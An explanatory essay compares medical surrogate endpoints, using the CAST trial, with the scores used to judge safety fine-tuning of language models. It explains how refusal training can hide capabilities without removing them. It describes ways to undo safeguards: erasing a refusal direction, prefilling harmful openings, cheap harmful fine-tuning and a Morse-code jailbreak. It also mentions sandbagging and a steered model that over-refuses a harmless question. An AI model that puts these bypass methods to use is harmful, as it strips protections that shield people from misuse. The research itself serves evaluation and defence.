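# Telling whether safety fine-tuning removes a behaviour or only hides it

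## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and their counterparts in AI safety

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to stop a language model from helping people do dangerous things. Developers usually judge it by how often the model declines harmful requests, or how poorly it answers questions about a subject the training was meant to erase. These scores don't show whether the model has lost the ability to help or has only stopped showing it. Medicine has long had a similar problem. Doctors often cannot wait to see whether a treatment saves lives, so they measure something that changes sooner, which sometimes misleads them. The classic case is a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s.

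### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, in which the lower chambers contract before they have filled. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested whether suppressing the beats kept people alive. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the trial enrolled patients with mild or no symptoms who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had six or more extra beats an hour on a portable monitor.

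Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats went away. That left 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75 percent (CAST Investigators, *Preliminary report*, 1989). They then gave some of these patients the drug and the rest a placebo, so everyone in the comparison was already a success by the measure doctors had been using.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and found 56 deaths among 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and 22 among 725 on placebo. The death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times that on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo after an average of ten months, a ratio of about 2.4. Much of the excess came from arrhythmia, which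 the drugs should have prevented. In the *Preliminary report*, deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests together totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

The reasoning behind the drugs had been reasonable. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, gives the standard argument: extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that kills within minutes unless someone shocks the heart, and population studies had linked between 25 and 50 percent of sudden cardiac deaths to arrhythmias. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that patients with frequent extra beats were at higher risk even after researchers allowed for how well the heart was pumping. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the companies' own data covered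 more than 3,000 patients and gave no indication of the harm. Extra deaths among people with heart disease are hard to notice without a placebo group for comparison. When the news broke, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one drug or the other.

Experts may have agreed less than they appeared to. Leefmann accepts, for the sake of argument, an account by the philosopher Bennett Holman in which Bernard Lown, a prominent champion of the idea that extra beats set off sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. Holman says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to settle whether approval trials should count deaths or extra beats. A chairman with industry support steered it towards extra beats, which were cheaper to study. The FDA went along, although several of its own people acknowledged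 that suppression did not guarantee any benefit.

How the drugs killed patients is still partly conjecture. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, favour an explanation in which the drug slows the electrical signal as it crosses muscle that is short of blood, so that the signal can loop back and set off a dangerous rhythm. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, list the same mechanism as one of several candidates. They also report that moricizine, the third drug in the trial, did similarly badly when the investigators later tested it separately. Beta blockers improved survival in this kind of patient, though Maloney observes that they apparently did not do so by reducing the extra beats. A drug could therefore suppress the extra beats and still increase deaths, or improve survival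 by some other means.

### Surrogate endpoints and target outcomes

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, called the target outcome, because it is quicker, cheaper or safer to observe. Before CAST, extra beats per hour were the surrogate and death was the target. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate a little more narrowly, as a replacement for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives" that researchers expect, on some scientific ground, to predict the treatment's effect on those outcomes. That expectation can be wrong.

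The most obvious reason to use a surrogate endpoint is to save time. In one form of early breast cancer, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, estimate that it takes about 13 years for a fifth of patients to die but only about 6 for a fifth to relapse or die, so a trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can report in roughly half the time. Shorter trials with fewer patients also cost less. There are also ethical reasons, since a trial that counts only deaths has to continue until enough patients have died. Manyara and colleagues cite estimates that between 20 and 78 percent of trials use a surrogate as their main measure, depending on the disease and on how "surrogate" is defined.

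After CAST, cardiologists largely gave up surrogates. According to the National Academies, large trials that measured patient outcomes became the norm in cardiology within a few years, while other fields lacked the money for such trials and kept arguing for surrogates. Regulators never stopped accepting them, and the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* lists 328 approvals up to the end of 2024. The FDA grades surrogates as candidate, reasonably likely or validated, depending on the evidence behind them. Some have enough evidence to count as validated, such as lower blood pressure, which the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, accepts as a surrogate for fewer strokes, heart attacks and deaths. Some surrogates can be trusted and others can't, so each has to be judged on its own evidence.

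### Why correlation is not enough

A measure must do more than predict an outcome well to be a good surrogate for it. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) sets two conditions: the surrogate must correlate with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture its net effect on the outcome. Extra heartbeats met only the first condition. Correlation describes how patients differ from one another, but a doctor prescribing a drug needs to know what happens when treatment changes the surrogate.

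A surrogate and an outcome can diverge for several reasons. One is that they may share a cause. If damaged heart muscle produces both extra beats and deaths, suppressing the beats leaves the damage unchanged. Researchers can adjust for the common causes they know about, as they had done with the heart's pumping strength, but Buyse and colleagues stress that nobody can adjust for the unknown ones.

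A treatment may also affect the outcome through a path that bypasses the surrogate, which is the most likely explanation for the CAST results. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, give hormone replacement therapy as another example. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that a combination of oestrogen and progestin increased cardiac events.

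A difference in the surrogate can also fail to predict a difference in survival because doctors act on what the surrogate shows. If a breast tumour is still there after the first round of drugs, doctors may follow up with harsher treatment. If that treatment works, patients who got the weaker first drug live as long as the others, despite their worse results on the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues think this is arguably the most important reason such predictions fail.

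The medical example that applies best to language models is a surrogate that counts different kinds of things together. Baker and Kramer discuss bowel growths, only some of which can turn into cancer. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 have growths, and 40 of them have the dangerous kind. A drug that clears harmless growths from 100 people halves the number of people with growths but prevents no cancers. These numbers are invented, but a trial of the drug finasteride found a similar pattern: fewer men taking it had prostate cancer, but more had the aggressive form. A safety score can also improve this way if training fixes the model's responses to the clumsy requests that make up most of a test set but not to the few competent ones.

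A treatment can improve a surrogate score and still raise risk, even when the surrogate predicts risk perfectly within both the treated and untreated groups. If risk equals the surrogate score in the untreated group but is three times the score in the treated group, a treatment that cuts the average score from 10 to 5 raises the average risk from 10 to 15. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

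Evidence for a surrogate comes from a set of past trials in which researchers measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and can check whether treatments that moved the surrogate further also moved the outcome further. Even so, DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate that holds for one class of drugs may fail for another, or for another drug in the same class. Doctors can also generalise too far from unfavourable results. Karakasis and colleagues complain that they have done this with CAST, applying a trial mostly of people with recent heart attacks and weakened hearts to nearly every kind of structural heart disease.

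### How developers make a language model safer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine those predictions. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from that text, including whatever it contained about poisons, pathogens or breaking into computers. Fine-tuning then trains the same weights for a much shorter time on a narrower set of examples or goals.

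Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers track it with the refusal rate, the share of requests in a set that the model declines.

An output filter is a separate program, often itself a model, that checks a model's output and stops harmful text before it reaches the user. Its score is the block rate, the share of harmful exchanges it stops.

Unlearning is training meant to delete chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. The usual score is forget accuracy, the model's accuracy on questions about the chosen knowledge, where lower is better.

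A jailbreak is an input, such as a role-play or a disguised request, that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. What else an attacker can try depends on how the developer releases the model. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and can't access the weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them without a filter and train them further.

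The terms of the drug trial then translate as follows.

| Term | In CAST | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Encainide or flecainide | A safety intervention: refusal training, an output filter or unlearning |
| Trial | Drug against placebo in heart attack survivors | One intervention tested on one model |
| Surrogate endpoint | Extra heartbeats per hour | Refusal rate, block rate or forget accuracy |
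| Target outcome | Death | What remains in the model: the capability or disposition itself |

"Capability" in the last row means what a model can do when someone skilled tries to get the most out of it, and "disposition" means what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. Output filters fit the table awkwardly because they don't change the model's weights, so we know without an experiment that everything in the model beforehand is still there, whatever the block rate. Refusal training and unlearning do change the weights, and for them the score leaves open whether the behaviour was removed or only hidden.

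### Where the analogy is weak

CAST could only get its answer by counting deaths. A model is a file, so a developer can attack a copy, ruin it and start again the next day without hurting anyone. The copy from before the intervention is also a better control than any placebo group, because it differs from the treated model only in the intervention. Two of medicine's reasons for relying on surrogates, the years of waiting and the ethics of letting patients come to harm, therefore mostly don't apply. The remaining reason is expense, which is a much weaker justification than cardiologists had. Measuring a refusal rate takes a list of prompts and a way to grade the answers, whereas a serious attempt to recover a suppressed capability takes skilled people and computing time.

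Medicine has it easier in another respect, because a death needs no interpretation, whereas researchers can only infer what capability remains in a model from attempts to elicit it. A successful attempt shows that the capability was still there, provided that the attempt did not teach it, but a failed attempt may only have been too weak.

Some users of a language model deliberately try to bring back the behaviour that fine-tuning suppressed, whereas nobody in CAST was trying to bring the arrhythmias back. These users can keep trying, which makes a high average refusal rate less reassuring. If a model declines 99 percent of the variants of a dangerous request, and an attacker tries 300 variants whose chances are independent, the attacker has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because repeating a hopeless trick doesn't improve the attacker's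 chances, while learning from near misses improves them a lot. A 99 percent success rate would be excellent for a drug, but for a safeguard the remaining 1 percent may matter more, since one determined person can find a variant that works and share it.

Another difference is that a drug trial averages over hundreds of patients, while a test of a safety intervention may put thousands of prompts to one model. Adding prompts makes the estimate of that model's refusal rate more precise, but doesn't show how the same training would affect another model.

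CAST is also an extreme case, because the drugs made the target outcome worse. A more common and milder worry about safety training is that the score improves a great deal while the underlying capability hardly changes. The bowel growths are a closer parallel to this. Telling whether it has happened requires a definition of what counts as removing a capability.

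## What it would mean for a capability to be removed

"Removed" has no settled meaning. Roughly, a capability is hidden if it is absent from a model's ordinary outputs but someone can restore it without teaching the model the information or skill again. It is removed if restoring it requires that teaching. There are at least four ways to make this distinction precise, and a capability can count as removed under one but not another.

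| Definition | A capability is removed if |
|---|---|
| Information | the weights would be no different had the fact been different |
| Retraining | the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data |
| Cost | getting the capability back costs as much as learning it for the first time |
| Access | a stated class of users, with stated methods, cannot reach it |

### Information: no trace of the fact in the weights

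The strictest definition comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and the training data had said so throughout. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should not be predictably different. They can vary because training involves chance, but not because the answer changed. In symbols:

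I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the answer to the question, θ is the weights after the original training, and U is the unlearning process, so U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent.

The formula is easier to follow with a coin toss, because a founding date isn't random. Suppose we train the model many times, and before each run a coin toss decides whether every document gives the year as 1948 or 1949. The toss carries one bit of information. After unlearning, an expert who hasn't seen the coin studies the weights and guesses how it landed. If even the best possible expert is right only half the time, the weights carry none of that information and the fact is gone. If the expert is right 90 percent of the time whichever way the coin landed, the weights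 still carry at least 0.53 of a bit.

By this definition, a model that always picks the wrong year on a two-choice question has forgotten nothing, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can work out the right year. An accuracy of zero is therefore as much a sign of retained knowledge as an accuracy of 100 percent. Removal would bring accuracy to 50 percent, but so would training the model to answer at random while the year stays in its weights.

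*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) applies similar mathematics to the inside of a model. It separates the decoder, which turns internal states into words, from the layers that produce those states. Changing only the decoder can reduce the information visible in the output to nearly zero without changing the amount in the internal states.

The definition works for facts that nobody could guess. Deeb and Roger restrict it to these, since general knowledge is enough to rule out that the WHO was founded a million years ago. Other facts can be inferred from related ones. For example, an article about the WHO's fiftieth anniversary in 1998 reveals the year it was founded. When a chemical reaction follows from general principles, it is hard even to say what a different answer would mean if the rest of chemistry stayed the same. The definition fits skills even less well, because a skill such as programming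 isn't the answer to a question, so there is no Y. Deeb and Roger say that their method does not cover programming.

A developer can't calculate the mutual information directly, because they have one model rather than thousands of coin-toss runs. Deeb and Roger estimate it from how many unlearned facts come back when they retrain the model on other facts. The formula also doesn't require the model to keep any of its other capabilities, so overwriting every weight with random numbers would satisfy it perfectly.

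### Retraining: the same model as if the data had never been there

A natural repair is to compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) calls such a retrained model the accepted gold standard for forgetting. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between the range of models that each procedure could produce. Exact unlearning requires the two ranges to be identical. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, also give the usual approximate version: for any set of possible models τ,

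Pr(unlearned model is in τ) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in τ) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that set the tolerance. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, and 2 percent of retrained models would have some property, such as answering a particular question correctly, then at most about 2.3 percent of unlearned models may have it.

Random weights fail this test, as they should. But the test needs a comparison model, and retraining a large model from scratch for each deletion is too expensive. Cheaper methods with mathematical guarantees either split up the training in advance or assume a much simpler kind of model, and *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* notes that the guarantees don't carry over to full language models.

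Someone also has to decide which data to leave out. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model reproducing particular songs and books. Quotations and near-duplicates of the text may be scattered through a vast training set, and selecting passages by matching words or exact strings often led to weak suppression. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because people had photographed him at places like Disney World and released the photographs under those licences.

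Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Training changes the weights in small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples, and they showed that different batches can produce almost exactly the same step. Someone can therefore replace every batch that contained the unwanted data with one that didn't and arrive at practically the same model. They conclude that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a model has unlearned anything, and that a developer can only prove which procedure it followed.

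That is a serious problem for a person who wants their medical records out of a model. It matters less for dangerous capabilities, where the question is what the model can do, not where it learned to do it. If harmless data could have produced the same weights, deleting the harmful data would not have removed the capability.

### What a model can infer or a user can supply

A model may be able to reconstruct deleted knowledge from what it still knows, which undermines retraining as a definition of removing a capability, even with unlimited money. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer perfectly deletes everything about tigers, but the model still knows about cats and still needs "big"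 and "striped" for zebras. A user who describes a big striped cat in the prompt can then get the model to reason about tigers, whatever name the user gives them. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Deleting "striped" as well would prevent it, but the model would also lose its knowledge of zebras.

Bogen and colleagues argue that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from what a high school chemistry course teaches, but that deleting this material would ruin the model for many legitimate users. Even in simpler cases, deleting data does not guarantee that a model won't output it. A model that knows what phone numbers look like can still produce a particular number after its developer has deleted every record of it.

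If the model can infer the missing knowledge from what remains, the capability was never removed, even though the data were. If the user has to supply the knowledge, the model had lost it, though that loss may offer little protection. It offers none in the tiger example, because one sentence restores the knowledge. *UnUnlearning* makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how much a user would have to supply in realistic cases. A user who needed to paste in years of laboratory experience would have little use for the model's help. Unlearning a recipe would not stop the intermediate user whom Bogen and colleagues describe, who already has the recipe from elsewhere and wants the model to explain the parts they don't understand.

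### Cost: as expensive as learning it for the first time

Skills need a definition of removal that doesn't depend on isolated facts or a list of documents. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activations) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This distinction is too simple for unlearned models, since Deeb and Roger recovered facts by training on data that did not contain them. A better test of removal is whether restoring the capability takes as much data and computing time as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

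Relearning time has to be compared with the time a model never trained on the capability takes to learn it. Suppose an unlearned model regains its old score after 500 training examples. Most of the capability was still there if a never-trained model needs 50,000 examples to reach that score, but hardly any was if it needs 550. Deeb and Roger object that earlier studies of relearning time lacked a reliable baseline of this kind, so their results couldn't show whether a capability was hidden or removed. Models trained on data filtered to exclude the relevant material can provide that baseline.

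Even with a baseline, the effort needed to recover a capability can mislead, because some methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune without deleting anything. The effort also depends on how one tries to recover the capability. One that takes weeks to restore through training may come back with a clever prompt. Even when a capability is truly gone, a model that already knows most of the subject may need little training to learn the dangerous remainder for the first time, in which case removing the capability adds little safety.

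The definition based on the effort needed to restore a capability is still the most useful of the four for skills, because it applies as readily to programming as to recalling dates, and it gives degrees of removal instead of a yes or no.

### Access: out of reach of stated users and methods

Deeb and Roger concede that removal is more than safety strictly requires, and that it may be enough to make a capability hard to reach. Under the access definition, a capability counts as removed if it is hard for specified attackers to reach. Shankar and colleagues use three standard classes of attacker from computer security. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies, a grey-box attacker also knows something about the model's design or how its developer carried out the unlearning, and a white-box attacker has the weights. They judge that suppressing outputs is enough to stop a black-box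 attacker from extracting copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge, they require equivalence to a retrained model, which none of the methods they reviewed achieves.

The law sometimes requires only that access to information be limited. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the right to be forgotten. Google had to suppress certain results in the versions of its search engine for EU countries, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

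A claim about access can become false without any change to the model. If someone steals the weights of a closed model, attackers who had only black-box access can gain white-box access. The claim can also fail because nobody thought to list a particular method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. Access is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release a model, but a claim about access describes a capability that is hidden from particular people.

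### Capability and disposition

Safety training often aims to change a model's disposition, which much of the literature calls its "propensity". Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They compare such a model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and who still has that ability even though he may get one wrong in bad light or when distracted. Similarly, a model that refuses a request in ordinary use but answers it after a jailbreak had the capability all along.

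Tests can measure a model's capabilities and tendencies separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared models with similar capabilities and found that differences in tendencies such as risk aversion predictably changed how well they did on tasks. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives separate scores for a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to adversarial questioning and the harmfulness of its answers, because none of these determines the others. For example, a model may know a great deal but refuse to share it, or it may refuse nearly always but give usable instructions when it does answer.

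A developer can remove a disposition and leave the ability intact. Suppose a model used to suggest unsafe shortcuts to people who had asked only for advice on a repair. If training stops this in every kind of conversation, the disposition has gone, even if the model could still describe the shortcuts on request. The training has then succeeded in stopping unsolicited suggestions, but it hasn't prevented misuse, because a user who already intends to do something unsafe needs only the model's ability.

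Capabilities and dispositions also require different evidence. Fine-tuning a model until it complies with dangerous requests can show that it already had the knowledge, but not that a tendency to comply had survived, because the fine-tuning may have created that tendency. To learn about a disposition, researchers have to observe the model in many situations, including unfamiliar ones, without changing it first.

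### What successes and failures prove

One clear recovery is enough to show that a model has a capability, unless the recovery method taught the model that capability or it succeeded by luck. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that outputs 57 when told to pick a random number between 50 and 60. If the prompt also happened to ask for 23 + 34, the answer would be right but wouldn't be evidence that the model can add.

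A failure proves much less, because the attempt may have been too weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt. When allowed several attempts, it exploited all of them, 20 times as many as the first evaluation found.

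Repeating a failed method helps only a little in showing that a capability is gone, because a different method might still succeed even after a long run of failures. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. They add that a model might deliberately underperform during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

Failing to find a capability never proves that it is gone, but it can be good evidence if the test is known to be strong. Suppose there is an even chance that a model still has a capability, and that the test detects it 90 percent of the time when it is present and never when it is absent. A failure then lowers the chance from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the test detects it only 30 percent of the time, a failure lowers the chance to only about 41 percent. The value of a null result therefore depends on how often the same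 test succeeds on models known to have the capability.

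## What refusal training changes in a model and how easily it is undone

Refusal training rewards a model for declining certain requests, but not for losing the knowledge it would have used to answer them. Evidence from models' internals and from attempts to reverse the training suggests that the knowledge usually remains.

### What refusal training optimises

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the request and what it has written so far. Refusal training changes those probabilities, usually in two stages.

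In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies harmful requests together with suitable refusals, and training adjusts the weights to make those refusals more probable. For a request x and a refusal y, training reduces

loss = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π is the probability of token y_t, given the request and the earlier tokens of the refusal. The loss is low when every token of the refusal is highly probable.

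Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give the loss for a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the preferred answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original. N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the constant β. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If β is 1, and training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss falls to 0.22.

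A model can achieve that whole reduction without forgetting anything, because the reduction depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Another common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores the model's own answers and usually adds a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. The penalty protects useful abilities, but it also discourages the large changes that deleting a body of knowledge would probably require.

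Neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF gives the model much practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that people who write example refusals don't start them with half of a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would be penalised.

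### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Some early evidence on what fine-tuning does inside a model came from models built for the purpose. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained a small model to count how often one letter appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the second letter appeared exactly once more than the first, so the model could succeed by adding one to its count of the first letter.

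Fine-tuning made accuracy on the original task collapse, but deleting between 5 and 15 neurons (single units of the network) was enough to improve it again, and a simple classifier could often still read the count for the original task from the model's internal state. Jain and colleagues call the small part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper". In some of their tests, faster training did more damage to the original skill, so fine-tuning can erode a capability, but it mostly didn't at the gentler settings common in practice.

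In an experiment closer to safety training, they taught small models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. At first, one of these models and a control that had never seen a twist both wrote twists in 12 percent of their stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56 percent and the control 31 percent. After 300 steps they were at 69 and 44 percent, and by 3,000 the control had caught up. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept some of its earlier training on twists, which the control lacked.

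The published percentages are rough. All but one are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 16 stories. Several of the other fine-tuned models were still writing many twists before retraining began. The control makes this better evidence than most, but the models were very small and the skill was harmless.

Lee and colleagues identified components of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, that made abusive language more likely, then used DPO, a form of preference training, to discourage such language. The average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the components themselves hardly changed. Small shifts throughout the earlier layers had moved the model's internal state so that it triggered them less. When the researchers made seven of the components easier to trigger, the score returned to 0.458, with no loss of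 fluency by their measure.

Jain and colleagues found the change in a few places, while Lee and colleagues found it spread thinly across the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the pressure to stay close to the original model may explain the difference. In both studies, the model's original mechanisms were still there after training.

### Is refusal a single direction?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied how chatbots decline dangerous requests, which neither earlier experiment did. It covered 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a particular pattern of change across the numbers.

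"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" compared models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests and found, in each model, one direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

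The effect varied a good deal between models. On a test of 159 harmful requests, erasing the direction raised Qwen 7B's answer rate from 7 to 79 percent. After the same change, Llama-2 7B answered 80 percent, but only 23 percent when it had its default system prompt, a standing set of instructions that includes safety guidelines. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of those guidelines fully explains the gap. With their default prompts, the Llama models could still refuse many requests after the direction was erased.

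Later work has complicated the single-direction account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, questions too vague to answer and requests that assume the model has a body. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

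Adding any of these directions made a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction had little effect on how often the model refused and mainly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing was more selective: without the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together suppressed refusals in every category.

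A single direction is therefore too simple a description of refusal in general, though it remains a fair approximation for safety refusals in the models tested. The number of dimensions matters for understanding or monitoring refusal, but less for judging whether a capability is gone, because either way researchers can switch off refusals by changing a narrow part of the model's activity, and the model then answers.

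### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Erasing refusal may therefore leave a model still able to tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. Activations for a harmful request that the model was going to answer clustered with those for harmful requests at the first position and with those for accepted requests at the second.

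To test whether the difference was causal, the researchers gave the model harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is more convincing, since pushing a model towards refusal should not make it say "Certainly". The second is ambiguous, because "No" is both the correct answer to a harmless request and a word that might begin a refusal. A commenter on the researchers' post about the work objected that a true refusal would decline to answer at all. The researchers accepted that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words, and said it was an open question whether models represent the idea of declining.

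Zhao and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The models now complied, but their internal signal of harmfulness had barely changed. This suggests that fine-tuning left this signal largely intact but disconnected it from refusal. The signal may also be useful for defence, since a detector built on it in Qwen2 caught 75 percent of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) trains models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions move together, which should make it harder to suppress one without the other.

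### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusal training also affects the start of an answer more than the rest. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96 percent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. A model trained on enough text already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training mostly has to teach the opening words.

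Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models produced harmful content more than half the time, up from nearly never. The researchers also measured how far the trained and base models' predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, when the safety-trained models predicted similarly to the base models.

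That was the situation in 2024, and two later papers qualify it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' activations still indicate harmfulness well into a harmful answer, and do so more clearly as the answer goes on. The signal is clearest when one inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and reads the activations there. The model has the information it would need to stop, but standard training doesn't make the model use it.

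*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that safety training can affect later tokens in an answer. In all three models tested, presenting the training examples in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much overall as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the suppression was 2.7 times as large. The resulting models also held up better when an attacker supplied the start of the answer. Shallow safety therefore results from the usual training method, and developers can improve on it. However, the deeper training still hides the capability, by lowering the probability of harmful text at more positions.

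### Reversing refusals on purpose

If refusal training leaves a capability in place, a small amount of further training should bring the behaviour back. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading closed model, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 and made the model respond to nearly any harmful instruction, although developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

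In the 2024 study of the first few tokens, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates to the weights, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The model's predictions for the opening tokens changed most, which fits the idea that the fine-tuning was mainly undoing a habit of opening with a refusal.

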